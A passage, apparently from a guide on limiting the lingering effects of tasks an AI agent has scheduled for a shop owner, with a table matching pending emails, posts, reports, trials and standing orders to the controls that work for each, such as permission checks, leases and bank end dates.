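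Most limits also need the holder's cooperation. The owner can change the report script without help, but a bank has to offer end dates, and a mail provider would have to add a permission check when it sends a message. The merchant has the least reason to help, because it earns money from renewals that nobody stops.

### Which limit suits which effect

| Pending effect | Limit that works | Why it works | Limit that fails, and why |
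|---|---|---|---|
| Email to customers | Keep it on the shop's server and check for permission at 09:00 on Thursday | The owner can read the final text and can still cancel on Wednesday | A rate cap: sending to 1,200 people may count as one action |
| Social media post | The same check, or approval before the agent schedules it | The text is fixed and no later step depends on it | A monthly lease: the post goes out once, within days |
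| Weekday report | A lease to 31 March, checked by the script | The owner controls the server and the script | Approval of every run: 82 questions about a harmless email |
| Design tool | Cancel straight after sign-up | Silence then ends the trial instead of starting a charge | A lease on the agent's permissions: the merchant starts the charge |
| Standing order | An end date at the bank, with a reminder to two people | The bank enforces the date, and the reminder protects a payment the shop needs | An outbox alone: once released, the order has no end |
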